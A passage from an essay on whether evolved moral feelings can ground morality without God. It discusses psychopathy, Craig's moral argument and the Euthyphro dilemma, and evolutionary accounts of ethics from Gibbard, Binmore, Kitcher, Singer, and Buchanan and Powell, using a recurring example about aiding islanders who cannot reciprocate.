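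### People without moral feelings

Selection has given most people motives to be moral, so the dispute about authority seldom affects how they behave. It matters most for people who lack those motives. Psychopaths, whom psychiatrists describe as having little guilt or concern for others, may make up about one per cent of the population. In 1995 James Blair reported that psychopathic patients in high-security British hospitals did not distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues gave a similar test to 109 American prisoners, but told them how many of the acts on the list were moral wrongs. A prisoner's overall degree of psychopathy did not predict how well he distinguished moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Psychopaths may therefore know moral rules about as well as anyone else, but care as little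 about breaking them as Foot's skeptic cares about breaking the rules of etiquette.

Evolution may have helped produce some of these people. The psychologist Linda Mealey proposed in 1995 that cheating does best when it is rare, because people who seldom meet cheats are not on their guard. Selection could then preserve a small minority of cheats. Other researchers think psychopathy is a disorder, with causes that include harmful genes and bad upbringing. If Mealey is right, the absence of guilt is as much a product of selection as guilt is, which supports Huxley's remark about the thief and the philanthropist.

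Levy's comparison of morality with colour only partly helps to show that everyone has a reason to be moral. He says that nearly everyone shares the same moral reactions, and that the exceptions have an abnormality, such as psychopathy, which he likens to blindness. A colour-blind man can learn from others which traffic light is red, and has a reason to do so because he wants to cross the road safely. A psychopath can also learn from others which acts are cruel, but he may want to know only so that he can avoid getting caught. In that case he has moral knowledge but no reason to be kind.

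Real psychopaths often lack the sensible knave's prudence. The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley described intelligent patients who repeatedly threw away jobs and marriages for trifling gains. Hume's warning that knaves lose by their knavery applies well to them, but they don't act on it, and some may be unable to. Levy notes that people excuse those who cannot understand moral demands or control themselves, such as very young children. If a psychopath belongs with them, he is hard to blame, and his indifference does not refute Kant, who was writing about beings capable of acting on reasons. If he understands the demands and can control himself, he is a knave without scruples. Foot would call him wicked but not irrational, Gauthier could persuade him only if others could read his character, and Korsgaard would have to convince him that other people's humanity counts.

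Unlike the knave, most people who wonder whether they should bother to be good already have some concern for others. A woman who finds a wallet on an empty platform and asks herself why she should return it usually feels some concern for the owner and some unease about keeping the money. On reflection, she may decide that the concern is worth acting on and that the unease is partly a fear of being seen. On Foot's 1972 view, her concern already gives her a reason to return the wallet, so she doesn't need an argument that would also persuade the knave.

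## Whether God would give morality a firmer basis

Evolution cannot show the careful knave that he must return the wallet, and perhaps reason cannot either. Many of Dawkins's religious critics think this would be true in a world without God. They add that anyone who is sure the knave really does wrong already has evidence that God exists.

### Craig's moral argument

The best-known argument of this kind comes from the American philosopher William Lane Craig, who has defended Christianity in many public debates. Gel (2026), in *Objectively Wrong!*, gives the version that Craig finds most convincing:

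1. If there is no God, there are no objective moral values or duties.
2. There are objective moral values and duties.
3. Therefore there is a God.

"Objective" means independent of what any human being thinks. In his lecture *Can We Be Good Without God?*, Craig says that the Holocaust would still have been wrong if the Nazis had won the war and killed or brainwashed everyone who disagreed with them.

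Craig grants that atheists can lead good lives, sometimes better ones than Christians, and can know they ought to love their children. He asks what makes it true that they ought to. Dawkins cites Hauser's finding that atheists and believers judge moral dilemmas alike, but this doesn't bear on Craig's question. Middleton (2009), in *Can Morality Be Based in Our "Selfish" Evolutionary Past?*, complains that Dawkins confuses being moral without religion with morality existing without God. The complaint is fair, although Dawkins's imaginary apologist does ask about God rather than religion.

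Craig uses evolution to support step 1. He quotes Ruse's view that morality is "just an aid to survival and reproduction", and concludes that without God our morality is only the custom of a particular herd. A rapist would then be breaking a taboo, like a man who belches at dinner. The reasoning seems to be this:

1. If there is no God, people hold their moral beliefs only because evolution and upbringing gave them those beliefs.
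2. Evolution favoured the beliefs because they aided survival, which does not make them true.
3. Therefore, if there is no God, nothing makes them true.

Dawkins could accept the claim about survival, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because what causes a belief and what makes it true are usually different things. Craig says so himself later in the lecture, when he defends the existence of moral values against Ruse. He calls Ruse's reasoning at worst a "textbook example of the genetic fallacy", the mistake of rejecting a view because of how people came to hold it. If this reasoning is a fallacy when Ruse uses it against morality, Craig can't use it to show that atheists must give morality up.

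Craig's better reason is that he sees nothing about human beings that would make their morality true if there were no God. If evolution had run again and produced creatures with quite different values, he asks, what right would we have to call our values objective and theirs not? Unlike Street, Craig can say that Darwin's bees are wrong to kill their brothers, because his standard is God's character. But his argument now depends on there being no other standard, which evolution cannot establish.

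For step 2, Craig appeals to how people react when somebody wrongs them. He tells of a student who wrote a good paper arguing that all morality is relative. The professor failed it for being in a blue folder, and the student protested that this was unfair. Craig thinks the protest showed that the student did not really believe morality is relative, but someone who thinks fairness depends on shared human concerns could have made the same protest. In Reasonable Faith's *Our Grasp of Objective Moral Values*, Craig asks only that people weigh the alternatives and conclude that objective moral values probably exist.

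An atheist can also accept step 1 of the argument, deny that God exists, and conclude that there are no objective values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Arguments for the Existence of God*, Nietzsche thought that traditional Western morality fell along with belief in God, and theists sometimes cite both him and Mackie in support of their case. However, the two philosophers' views support only step 1.

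### The murderer who says "so what?"

The British theologian Keith Ward accepts more of Dawkins's case. In *The God gene*, a lecture he gave in London in November 2006, he agrees that natural selection probably produced sympathy and the sense of duty. He also thinks that people need no revelation to know that murder is wrong, since everyone has good reason not to want to be killed. But he imagines a murderer who admits all this and replies, "so what?", because the murder would make him a lot of money with little risk of getting caught.

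Dawkins calls on us to rebel against our genes. Ward asks why we should not also rebel against our belief in moral obligation, since natural selection produced that too. If altruism is an accident that aided survival long ago, Ward sees no positive reason to remain altruistic now. Dawkins could answer that people decide what to rebel against based on what they care about, and most of them care about others. That is a good answer for most people, but not for the murderer. Ward thinks obligation is fully compelling only if there is an "Impartial Reasoner" who requires us to be impartial and can ensure that goodness flourishes in the end.

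In an earlier lecture, *Religion, ethics and evolutionary psychology*, Ward calls the selfish gene a myth that makes human purpose and responsibility look like illusions. He is astonished that Dawkins also thinks consciousness has partly freed people from their genes. Since they agree on this, their dispute is mostly about Dawkins's metaphors. In *Religion, Morality and Meaning*, Alister McGrath (2016), another theologian, doubts that consciousness frees people, remarking that knowing you are in prison does not get you out. But couples who use contraception keep their genes from being passed on, and they do not need grace or salvation to do so.

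McGrath worries mainly about tyranny. In the 1930s, German lawyers who thought law was whatever the state enacted had no answer when the Nazis took over the state. He quotes the American philosopher Richard Rorty, who thought people create their own standards and accepted that nothing we say could show torturers they are betraying something within themselves. McGrath wants a standard above any society. But a torturer may be no more willing to listen to an appeal to God, and many who opposed the Nazis appealed to the victims' suffering.

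### The Euthyphro dilemma

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates questions a man who is prosecuting his own father for murder and is sure that the gods approve. Socrates asks whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. Philosophers now usually put the question in terms of one God and what is right.

According to divine command theory, acts are right because God commands them. If so, God could have made cruelty right by commanding it. Sterba (2024), in *An Ethics without God That Is Compatible with Darwinian Evolution*, quotes the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, who accepted that theft, adultery and even hatred of God would deserve credit if God commanded them. God's choice also looks arbitrary, because if nothing is right or wrong before he commands it, he has no moral reason to forbid murder rather than require it.

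If God commands acts because they are right, then murder was already wrong, perhaps because of what it does to the victim, and an atheist can give the same reason for not committing it. God might still know better than we do what is right, and might enforce it, but he would not make it right. The Christian writer C. S. Lewis held that God commands only what we ought to do anyway. Smythe and Rectenwald (2011), in *Craig on God and Morality*, argue similarly that some moral truths are necessary and hold whether or not God exists. If so, step 1 of Craig's argument is false.

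### Goodness as God's own nature

Craig rejects both answers. He identifies the good with God's nature, which is loving, just and kind, and thinks that God's commands express that nature and create our duties. On his view, these commands are not arbitrary, because a loving God could not command cruelty for its own sake, and God does not consult a standard outside himself.

The American philosopher Robert Adams worked out a more careful version of divine command theory, which applies only to obligation and not to goodness in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that all obligations come from social relationships, such as those of parents or citizens. Someone who breaks an obligation, unlike someone who makes a mistake in logic, deserves blame and has reason to feel guilty. Human societies sometimes demand evil things, so their demands cannot be the source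 of moral obligation, but the demands of a good and loving God could be. Adams also thinks that things other than God are good because they resemble him. Kindness is therefore good before God commands it, so he can have reasons for commanding it.

This deals with the charge that God might have commanded anything, but it raises Socrates' question in another form. Is God good because he is loving, or is love good only because God happens to be loving? If love would be good in any case, love is the standard, and if it would not, it is hard to see why we should admire God for being loving. Another American philosopher, William Alston, compared God to the metal bar in Paris that once defined the metre. Nothing further made that bar a metre long, and perhaps nothing further makes God good. But a bar of any length could have been the standard for the metre, and Christians do not think that any character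 could have been the standard of goodness.

Defenders reply that God's character could not have been different. That may be so, but it doesn't explain why the standard should be love. They can fairly say that explanations stop somewhere, and that a perfect being is a good place to stop. An atheist can equally stop at the badness of suffering, which leaves less to explain.

Sterba objects that God is the wrong kind of thing to be a moral standard. A moral standard is a guide for how to act, whereas God would be a rational being and so subject to moral requirements himself. Craig thinks instead that goodness must exist in a person, because generosity and fairness belong to persons. But health belongs to living bodies, and it can be good to be healthy even if nobody has ever been perfectly healthy.

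Gel objects to Craig on different grounds, using Aristotle's idea that acts are good when they help human beings flourish. Craig concedes that even without God it would make sense to speak of what makes people well off. Gel thinks objective morality requires nothing more. On his view, God's commands would be like a machine's manual, which is useful because the maker knows what damages the machine, but correct because of what the machine is like. Craig answers that guinea pigs can flourish too, and nobody thinks their flourishing creates moral duties. Gel replies that human beings necessarily seek human flourishing, not that of guinea pigs.

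His position has two drawbacks. If goodness depends on a species' nature, intelligent bees might do right by killing their brothers, though Gel suggests that becoming rational might change what is good for them. He also says that acting morally never goes against a person's true interests, which the careful knave would not accept without evidence.

### Why the knave should obey God

Divine punishment gives the knave a reason not to steal. On the earlier figures, a God who sees everything and punishes as severely as society does would leave him 9 units worse off after every theft. Neither Hume nor Gauthier could give the careful knave so effective a reason. However, Garth, in *Book Review—Why There Almost Certainly Is A God*, quotes Ward as expecting both judgment and the possibility of forgiveness, so a sensible knave might still steal and plan to repent later.

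Like the reasons Hume and Gauthier gave, this one appeals to what the knave wants, so it is not categorical. Ward makes a similar point about the Indian belief in karma, which he says turns morality into long-term prudence, although he adds that compassion lies behind it.

If the theist leaves out punishment, the knave can ask why he should do what God commands. God may have commanded obedience, but that command would bind the knave only if God's commands already did. God may have created him, but Sterba points out that a mother makes her child out of her own body and does not own it. God may be perfectly good, but the knave already accepts that honesty is good and does not care. Ward's best answer is that a person who loves God will want what God wants, and finds fulfilment in friendship with him. That would give believers a deep reason to be honest, but that reason depends on love, just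 as the reasons of Foot's honest man depend on his concern for his neighbours.

People also have to receive a command before it can bind them. Theists usually say that God speaks to everybody through conscience, so atheists can know their duties without knowing that God commands them. But people with little conscience may not receive these commands. According to a summary on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, Wielenberg objects that divine command theory implies that psychopaths have no moral obligations, so nothing they do is wrong. The philosopher Matthew Flannagan disputed this argument in 2021.

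Belief in God may help more in explaining how people know right from wrong. The Christian think tank Theos presents the theologian Angus Ritchie's argument that theism explains why our moral convictions contain some truth. That would answer Street's dilemma, since a God who wanted people to know right from wrong could have arranged for natural selection to give them mostly true moral beliefs. But God would then also have arranged a process that made people hostile to strangers. Ward attributes much of human greed and violence to free choices reinforced by culture, though he accepts that evolution also produced aggression.

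### What Dawkins says against religious morality

In *The God Delusion*, Dawkins criticizes people who behave well only because of a "great surveillance camera in the sky", and Craig agrees with him. Craig told the students that anyone who lives morally out of a morbid fear of hell does not understand the Christian God, and that he knew no Christian who lived like that. Pursey (2011), a blogger, notes that Dawkins soon admits that his imaginary apologist need not say people are good out of fear. So the criticism counts against some believers, but not against the claim that God is the source of right and wrong.

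Fear can also be useful without being admirable. bethinking's *The Dawkins Letters* asks Dawkins whether he would like the police removed from Oxford. His worries about the Montreal police strike and the divine spy camera suggest he would not. However, according to The Humanist's *Arbitrary Quotes, Arbitrary Morality*, he complained that *The Times* had taken his remarks about the camera out of context. Even if belief in God deters theft, the belief could still be false.

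Dawkins's better argument is that believers judge scripture by a standard that cannot come from scripture itself. He points out that the Old Testament praises Abraham for being willing to kill his son, and that modern believers do not stone people for working on the Sabbath. They keep the verses they approve of and ignore or reinterpret the rest, so they must have, in his words, "some independent criterion for deciding which are the moral bits".

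This is a strong objection to anyone who says that the Bible is the only source of moral knowledge. It is weaker against Craig and Ward, who think that God gave everybody a conscience, which believers can use to read scripture critically. It shows that people can recognise right and wrong without a holy book, but it doesn't show that right and wrong would exist without God. It is still a problem for Ockham's view, because a believer who says that God cannot really have commanded a massacre, since massacres are wrong, is judging reported commands by a standard of her own.

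Middleton asks Dawkins in return what standard he uses. Dawkins believes that morality has improved since Genghis Khan, and Middleton quotes Lewis's argument that calling one morality better than another means measuring both against a standard separate from either. Dawkins judges moralities largely by suffering, but he has not shown that people who don't care about suffering are mistaken.

### Moral facts without God

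Some atheists agree with Craig that objective values exist but deny that these depend on God. Iris Murdoch, the novelist and philosopher whom McGrath admires, did not believe in a personal God but thought goodness was a reality beyond us. McGrath finds her ideal too vague to guide anyone and thinks Christ supplies what it lacks. Enoch and Wielenberg, whose third-factor replies to Street appeared earlier, are more precise. They believe there are moral facts that are not part of the natural world that science studies and do not depend on God or human attitudes.

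Enoch argues that we can't do without moral facts when we deliberate. A woman wondering whether to return a wallet is usually trying to find the right answer, not just to discover what she wants most. Scientists believe in electrons because they need them to explain things, and Enoch thinks we are justified in believing in moral facts because we need them to decide what to do. Wielenberg holds that some moral facts, such as that pain is bad in itself, are basic and that nothing makes them true. On his view, an act of cruelty is wrong simply because it is cruel.

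Mackie's argument from queerness, in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), is that objective values would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe". Unlike a rock or a magnetic field, an objective value would by its nature give anyone who knew about it both a reason and a motive to pursue it. People would also need a special faculty to detect such values, since no ordinary sense could. Mackie also asked what connects the natural fact that an act causes pain for fun with the further fact that it is wrong.

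Craig similarly asks why "strange, nonnatural moral properties" should exist in a godless world, and why badness should attach to a man's beating his wife. Wielenberg replies that Craig needs the same sort of connection between God's commanding something and our having a duty to do it. Theists also believe that nothing made God exist, so they too accept unexplained facts. Mackie, who was an atheist, granted in *The Miracle of Theism* (1982) that objective values would make God's existence more probable, but he thought there were no such values.

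Realists have two good replies to Mackie. First, he thought that people ought to believe what the evidence supports, and this "ought" looks as odd as a moral one. If he gives up every "ought" of this kind, he can no longer say that anyone ought to accept his argument. Second, realists can drop the claim that everyone who knows a moral fact will feel moved by it. Moral facts then look less strange, but the knave can know all of them and still keep the wallet. Enoch would say that the knave is ignoring a reason to return it, while Foot in 1972 would have said that he has no such reason.

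Whether belief in these facts is mysticism depends on what Dawkins dislikes about religion. His main argument against God is that a mind able to design the universe would need even more explaining than the universe does. That argument doesn't apply to the fact that pain is bad, because that fact isn't a mind. But he also compares God to a teapot orbiting the sun, which nobody can disprove and nobody has reason to believe in, and he thinks that claims about what exists need evidence. No observation could reveal a moral fact that causes nothing. Enoch's argument from deliberation is evidence of a kind, though there may be no answer even when a person needs one.

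Dawkins could reject both God and moral facts outside nature without changing his account of how kindness evolved. He could still condemn the Holocaust by his own values, including in an imagined world where the Nazis had won and nobody was left to object. Craig would reply that the victorious Nazis could condemn Dawkins by their own values.

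## Moral codes built on evolved feelings without religion

Anyone who rejects both God and moral facts outside nature still needs some way to choose between Dawkins's values and the Nazis'. Several philosophers and scientists have tried to develop one that starts from evolved feelings. The hardest case for them is whether to help people who can do nothing in return. Suppose a rich country could rid a poor island of a parasitic disease. As in the food-sharing game, each mainlander would give up 1 unit and an islander would gain 3. The islanders have nothing to sell, no weapons and no powerful friends, and the disease cannot spread to the mainland. Do the mainlanders owe them anything?

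In 1751, Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought humanity would require us to treat them gently but justice would not restrain us, since justice exists because it is useful among people who can help or hurt one another. He added that Europeans had been tempted to see American Indians in this way, and had thrown off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity".

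### Big brains and changing opinion

Dawkins's proposal begins with the brain's capacity for foresight. In the discussion after his 2001 lecture, he said that selection favoured foresight because it helped individuals plan a hunt or store food for the winter, and that the ability to plan for the whole world's future was a by-product. He compared it to computers, which engineers built to do calculations but which turned out to be good at word processing and chess.

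This shows that the mainlanders could decide to cure the islanders, but not that they should. Dawkins's examples of values that defy the genes include concern for the planet and a determination to die in a jihad, so defying the genes does not show that a value is good. He also said that large brains let people take a long view of their own interests, but the cure brings the mainlanders nothing even in the long run.

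In *The God Delusion*, Dawkins adds that moral opinion changes over time, broadly in one direction, a change he calls the moral Zeitgeist, or spirit of the age. Most people once accepted slavery and thought that women should not vote. Dawkins quotes Darwin's defender Huxley as saying that no rational man believed the average black man to be the equal of the white. He also remarks that Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary during the invasion of Iraq, would have sounded like a bleeding-heart liberal in the Second World War. He attributes the change partly to leaders such as Martin Luther King and partly to better education, and leaves the rest of the explanation to psychologists and sociologists. His argument requires only that religion does not drive the change. The subject came up again in Reason's *Richard Dawkins*, a 2025 interview.

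A change of opinion need not be an improvement. If opinion had moved from opposing slavery to accepting it, people at the end would have thought the abolitionists backward. Dawkins therefore needs a standard that does not depend on which way opinion has moved, and he offers one rather casually. He copies a set of new Ten Commandments from a website and adds some of his own, such as not to discriminate by sex, race or, as far as possible, species. He also suggests, in the spirit of the American philosopher John Rawls, that we should devise our rules as if we did not know whether we would be at the top or the bottom of the pecking order.

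Somebody with an even chance of being a mainlander or an islander would expect to gain 1 unit from a rule requiring the cure, since half of 3 minus half of 1 is 1. By this test, the mainlanders owe the cure, and abolishing slavery was an improvement. But the mainlanders know they are mainlanders, and nothing in the biology requires them to reason as if they didn't.

### Judgements that express attitudes

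Expressivists, some of Hume's modern heirs, think that a moral judgement expresses an attitude, such as disapproval or the acceptance of a rule, rather than describing a fact. The American philosopher Allan Gibbard gave expressivism an evolutionary basis in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). He thinks that early humans needed to coordinate their feelings as well as their actions. If I feel guilty when you are angry with me, I apologise and we make peace, but if you are angry and I feel innocent, we may fight. People who could discuss absent or imaginary cases, and come to accept the same rules about when guilt and anger make sense, would have fought less. On Gibbard's view, calling an act wrong means accepting rules under which it makes sense for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to be angry.

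The British philosopher Peter Geach raised the best-known difficulty for views of this kind in the 1960s. Someone who says "if stealing is wrong, then getting your little brother to steal is wrong" is not expressing disapproval of stealing. Yet anyone who accepts this sentence and thinks that stealing is wrong must conclude that it is wrong to get your brother to steal. Expressivists have to explain why. Gibbard answers that each judgement rules out some of the complete sets of rules a person might live by. "Stealing is wrong" rules out every set that permits stealing. The sentence about the brother rules out every set that forbids stealing but permits getting him to do it. A person who accepts both has ruled out every set that permits getting him to steal.

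Simon Blackburn, another British philosopher, explains how expressivists can still talk as if some moral judgements were true whatever anyone thinks. When he says that it would be wrong to kick dogs even if everybody approved, he is expressing a disapproval that does not depend on who approves. Dawkins could use this to condemn the Nazis in a world where they had won. A mainlander could likewise say that his country would owe the islanders a cure even if none of his fellow citizens thought so.

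But a mainlander who thinks they owe nothing can talk in the same way, and expressivism gives no reason to side with either of them. The evolutionary part of Gibbard's theory does not help the islanders either, because their anger has no consequences for the mainland, so nobody there needs to coordinate with it. Blackburn would fairly reply that a theory of what moral judgements are is not meant to settle which ones we should make. An expressivist who wants to help the islanders therefore still has to find arguments for doing so.

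Sharon Street's own view gives an undecided person more guidance. She is a constructivist who holds that value depends on what follows from a person's own evaluations together with the ordinary facts. If I think I must catch a train and know I have to leave now to catch it, I can't consistently think I have no reason to leave. Suppose a mainlander believes children should not suffer when someone could easily prevent it, but has never heard of the island. On Street's view, she already has a reason to pay for the cure, and if she learned the facts and denied having that reason, she would be mistaken by her own standards.

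A mainlander who cares only about mainlanders, and whose other values fit with this, has no such reason. Street even agrees that Gibbard's imagined Caligula, who is perfectly consistent and wants above all to make other people suffer, would have reason to torture them. She replies that such a person would be far stranger than any human being we know. Since selection and upbringing have given nearly everyone some sympathy, her method gives the islanders more support in practice than this example suggests. But most mainlanders also want to spend money on their own children, and consistency does not determine how much of one aim they should give up for the other.

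### Choosing among stable arrangements

The British economist Ken Binmore relies much less on sympathy. *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (Binmore, 2006) summarises the theory in his 2005 book *Natural Justice*. He treats life in a band as a game that the same people play repeatedly. Such games have many equilibria, arrangements that nobody can gain by abandoning while everyone else keeps to them. Two hunters who expect to work together for years might divide 12 units of meat six and six, seven and five, or eight and four. Each can enforce the division by threatening to hunt with somebody else. They need to settle on one division without fighting, much as drivers need to settle on one side of the road, and Binmore thinks fairness evolved for this purpose.

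Binmore believes that people already use something like Rawls's test in small matters, such as how to share the washing-up. Rawls expected people to keep an agreement that they would have made without knowing their positions. But Binmore allows only agreements that people would still keep once they knew them, because a society has no outside power to enforce its basic rules. He also thinks that ideas of a fair share gradually adjust to people's bargaining power.

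The mainlanders could have a stable custom of helping the islanders. Suppose two mainlanders who share food get 2 units each at every meeting, the custom requires each to send 1 of these to the islanders, and everybody stops sharing for good with anyone who keeps his food. People who follow the custom are left with 1 unit per meeting, or 1/(1 − *w*) in all, where *w* is the chance of another meeting. Someone who keeps everything gets 3 units once and nothing afterwards, so the custom is stable if *w* is greater than 2/3. But if the mainlanders care only about their own food, they would all prefer the same custom without the gift, which leaves them with 2 units per meeting. Binmore's fairness norms select among efficient equilibria, in which nobody can do better unless somebody else does worse, so they would not select the custom with the gift. The islanders' 3 units do not count because the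 islanders are not players.

The economist Paul Seabright questions the assumption that people care only about themselves. In *The evolution of fairness norms*, Seabright (2006) argues that if they did, hunter-gatherers could have cooperated only by watching one another very reliably, and it would then be hard to explain why they evolved a sense of justice. He thinks people do care about others, though not always strongly, and that Binmore could add this to his theory.

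Even weak concern would make a large difference to the islanders. Suppose there are a hundred mainlanders, and each values a unit of food for an islander at one hundredth of a unit of his own. A mainlander who gives alone loses 1 unit and gets satisfaction worth 0.03. If all hundred give, each loses 1 and gets satisfaction worth 3. They would therefore all vote for a tax that made everyone give, though none of them would give alone. Dawkins made a related point in his lecture when he said that most people do not much mind sacrificing for the community if they are sure others are not getting out of it. The result depends on mainlanders caring whether the islanders are well, whoever helps them, because a mainlander who cares only about his own good deeds gets nothing from the other ninety-nine gifts.

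In *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, Torsell studies whether a dislike of inequality can survive competition with selfishness. In his approach, preferences determine how people bargain, and the results determine which preferences spread. People known to hate unequal shares might do well because others would make them better offers. That could explain why people object to getting less than a partner, but it gives no advantage to a mainlander who dislikes being richer than islanders he never bargains with.

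### Cooperation as the standard

Kim Sterelny and Ben Fraser argued in 2017 that moral truths are roughly the principles that support stable and beneficial cooperation. They think selection and experience both made moral beliefs partly accurate, as in the earlier example of the hunters who misjudged fairness and lost their partners. In their view, ordinary morality, like traditional knowledge of plants and animals, gets a good deal right, but they do not try to defend all of it.

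Curry developed a similar view in his thesis, arguing that moral values are the goals of adaptations for cooperation, such as caring for relatives, returning favours and settling disputes peacefully. He uses the common good to separate moral goals from other natural goals, such as getting the better of a rival, so he does not claim that whatever is natural is good. He denies trying to derive an "ought" from an "is", because he presents this as a theory of what moral values are.

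The theory fits the surveys in which people everywhere approved of the same kinds of cooperation. But a mainlander can agree that morality serves the common good and still ask whose good that is. The mainlanders and the islanders do not cooperate, so there are no facts about cooperation between them to get right. Curry's list also includes generous displays of status, which might make a gift to the islanders admirable but would not oblige the mainlanders to give it.

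Considering societies instead of individuals doesn't solve the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher David Copp's theory that the true moral code is the one that best enables a society to meet its needs, including stable cooperation, internal harmony and peaceful relations with its neighbours. But the mainland is already at peace with the islanders, who can't break that peace.

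Buchanan (2012), in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical*, criticises a view he calls morality as self-interested reciprocity, on which people have moral standing only because of what they can contribute or threaten. He finds it in Epicurus and Hobbes, with a hint of it in Hume, and most clearly in Gauthier. He thinks its ultimate practical expression was the Nazis' treatment of people they called "useless eaters". Curry's theory is broader, because kin selection explains why people care for helpless infants, but the islanders have no kin on the mainland. Buchanan counts the idea of human rights, which people have regardless of what they can do for others, as one of the great advances in morality.

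### Remedies for failures of altruism

The philosopher Philip Kitcher also starts from the ancestral band, but he gives morality a purpose that seems to include the islanders. In *Précis of The Ethical Project*, a summary of his 2011 book, Kitcher (2012) notes that chimpanzees and bonobos can live in mixed groups because they often adjust their wishes to those of others. They do not do this reliably, so they quarrel and then spend a long time making peace. He thinks that human ancestors had the same trouble until they learned to give themselves orders, such as "Don't do that!", when they were about to do something that usually caused a quarrel. They then discussed the problem together and agreed on rules, the earliest of which probably required people to share and forbade them to start violence. Kitcher describes these rules as remedies for altruism failures, in which one member of a group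 does not respond to what another plainly wants.

Kitcher admits that much of this history shows only how morality could have developed, but he uses it to explain what makes a moral change an improvement. He regards morality as a social technology. Transport improves when people can travel faster or more safely than before, not when it gets closer to some perfect vehicle. Likewise, morality progresses when it does its job better. Under one early form of retaliation, if a man killed someone else's child, the penalty was the death of his own child. Kitcher thinks punishing the killer instead was clearly progress. He calls a moral statement true if the rule behind it would survive all further progress. He expects a rough rule against lying to survive, because people who live together will always need information from one another.

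Kitcher's main example is John Woolman, an eighteenth-century American Quaker. When Woolman's employer asked him to draw up a contract for the sale of an enslaved woman, he did so but felt uneasy. He spent many years discussing slavery with other Christians, some of whom thought their religion permitted it. According to Kitcher, Woolman's journal records no moment of revelation. He could not tell from the unease itself that it was a moral insight, and he knew that most of his neighbours did not share it. He became confident only by arguing with them. Kitcher describes the eventual result as an agreement that ignoring the wishes of slaves was an altruism failure, although the slaves themselves had no part in the conversation.

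Ignoring the islanders looks like another altruism failure. Kitcher wants to extend the work of the first moral rules to the whole species, so that everyone has an equal chance of a worthwhile life, and he thinks fortunate people should do what they can to bring this about.

Buchanan objects that Kitcher confuses remedying altruism failures with avoiding the trouble they cause. Early humans had reason to remedy the failures because they caused trouble, and in a band that needed everybody's help, the only way to avoid that trouble was to take everybody's wishes into account. Later rulers could avoid it by frightening people into silence. Kitcher says that such rulers treat only the symptoms, but Buchanan asks why that should not be enough if the symptoms were the original problem. Rich countries are good at protecting themselves from the effects of other people's poverty, and the mainlanders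 do not even need protection.

In his book, Kitcher warned that the poor increasingly have "technological possibilities for violent retaliation". Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, reply that global inequality mostly harms the poor, and that the threat of terrorism is too uncertain to justify concern for everyone. The islanders pose no such threat.

In *Afterthoughts. Reply to Comments* (2012), Kitcher answers Buchanan's article by insisting that the original purpose was to remedy the failures themselves. He says that people now affect one another across the whole world, so they need to respond to a much wider range of people than their ancestors did. This is a good argument about countries that trade with one another or pollute one another's air, but it is weaker for the islanders, whom the mainlanders have neither harmed nor dealt with. Kitcher also accepts Buchanan's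 complaint that he had neglected the role of reasoning in moral change.

Morality has also acquired new purposes, such as helping people to develop their talents, so the mainlanders might prefer to spend the money on universities. O'Connor, Fulton and colleagues argue that when purposes conflict, Kitcher has to favour one of them, and that his theory of progress does not determine which. Kitcher replies that prioritising the original purpose is more coherent, because anyone who wants to ignore large numbers of people will find it hard to defend a rule for choosing them. But "mainlanders first" is a simple rule, and on his own account the first moral rules covered only members of the band.

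### Reasons to offer other people

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer had already described the reasoning that Kitcher left out. He accepts that kin selection and reciprocity gave people their first concern for others, and argues that having to justify themselves in public then pushes people towards impartial reasons. A hunter who wants a larger share of the meat will not persuade anyone by saying that it would be good for him. He has to give a reason that the others can accept, such as that he tracked the animal, and the same reason would then entitle anyone else who tracked an animal to a larger share.

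Singer compares reasoning to an escalator that may carry people further than they meant to go. Once I accept that my interests do not matter more than my neighbour's just because they are mine, I can ask why my band's interests should matter more than those of the band across the river. Singer thinks this reasoning leads to equal consideration for the interests of every creature that can suffer. By this standard, the mainlanders owe the islanders the cure, because 3 units for an islander outweigh 1 for a mainlander. They would then have to keep giving until another gift would take as much from them as it gave the islanders, which is far more than most people think they owe strangers.

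The argument may not extend beyond the group. The hunter had to persuade only members of his own group, and "because we are mainlanders" is a reason that every mainlander can accept. Singer would reply that favouring mainlanders is as arbitrary as favouring oneself. That reply should trouble anyone who thinks that favouring one's own group needs a justification, but someone who thinks of his country as he thinks of his family may see nothing arbitrary about favouring it.

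Some historical evidence supports Singer. Quaker slave-owners stood to lose money by listening to Woolman, yet in 1776, four years after his death, the Quakers' governing meeting in Philadelphia barred its members from owning slaves. But other Christians heard similar arguments and were not persuaded, and it took a civil war to end slavery in the United States.

### When people can afford to care about outsiders

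Buchanan and Powell try to explain why such arguments succeed at some times and fail at others. They point to laws against cruelty to animals, public spending on people with severe disabilities and the idea of universal human rights. Supporting these does not help people leave more descendants. A country might produce more if it stopped supporting its disabled citizens, but most people would not accept that as a reason to stop. Buchanan and Powell conclude that selection for cooperation cannot explain such concern. Dawkins could explain part of it as misfiring pity, though pity alone would hardly produce laws that people maintain and fund year after year. Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite a worldwide survey in which nearly half of people had helped a stranger, but many of those strangers probably lived in the same town.

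Buchanan and Powell compare hostility to outsiders with the armour of water fleas. Some species grow spines and helmets only if the water they develop in contains chemical traces of predators, because armour slows them down and uses energy. On their theory, hostility also appears in response to danger and has drawbacks, since it prevents trade, marriage and alliances with other groups. They also describe the trait as a dial that can be set anywhere between hostility and openness. They call concern for outsiders a "luxury good", which is likely to be common and lasting only where people have escaped the harsh conditions of the ancestral world. Safety alone is not enough, because such concern also depends on markets, institutions and people's ability to reason about morality.

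They cite studies that found more hostility to outsiders in populations with more infectious disease, and a finding by Henrich's team that people who buy more of their food treat strangers more fairly. Both findings are correlations. They also say that people in societies without developed markets have few qualms about dividing money very unfairly. That exaggerates the difference, because even the Machiguenga offered about a quarter of the sum on average.

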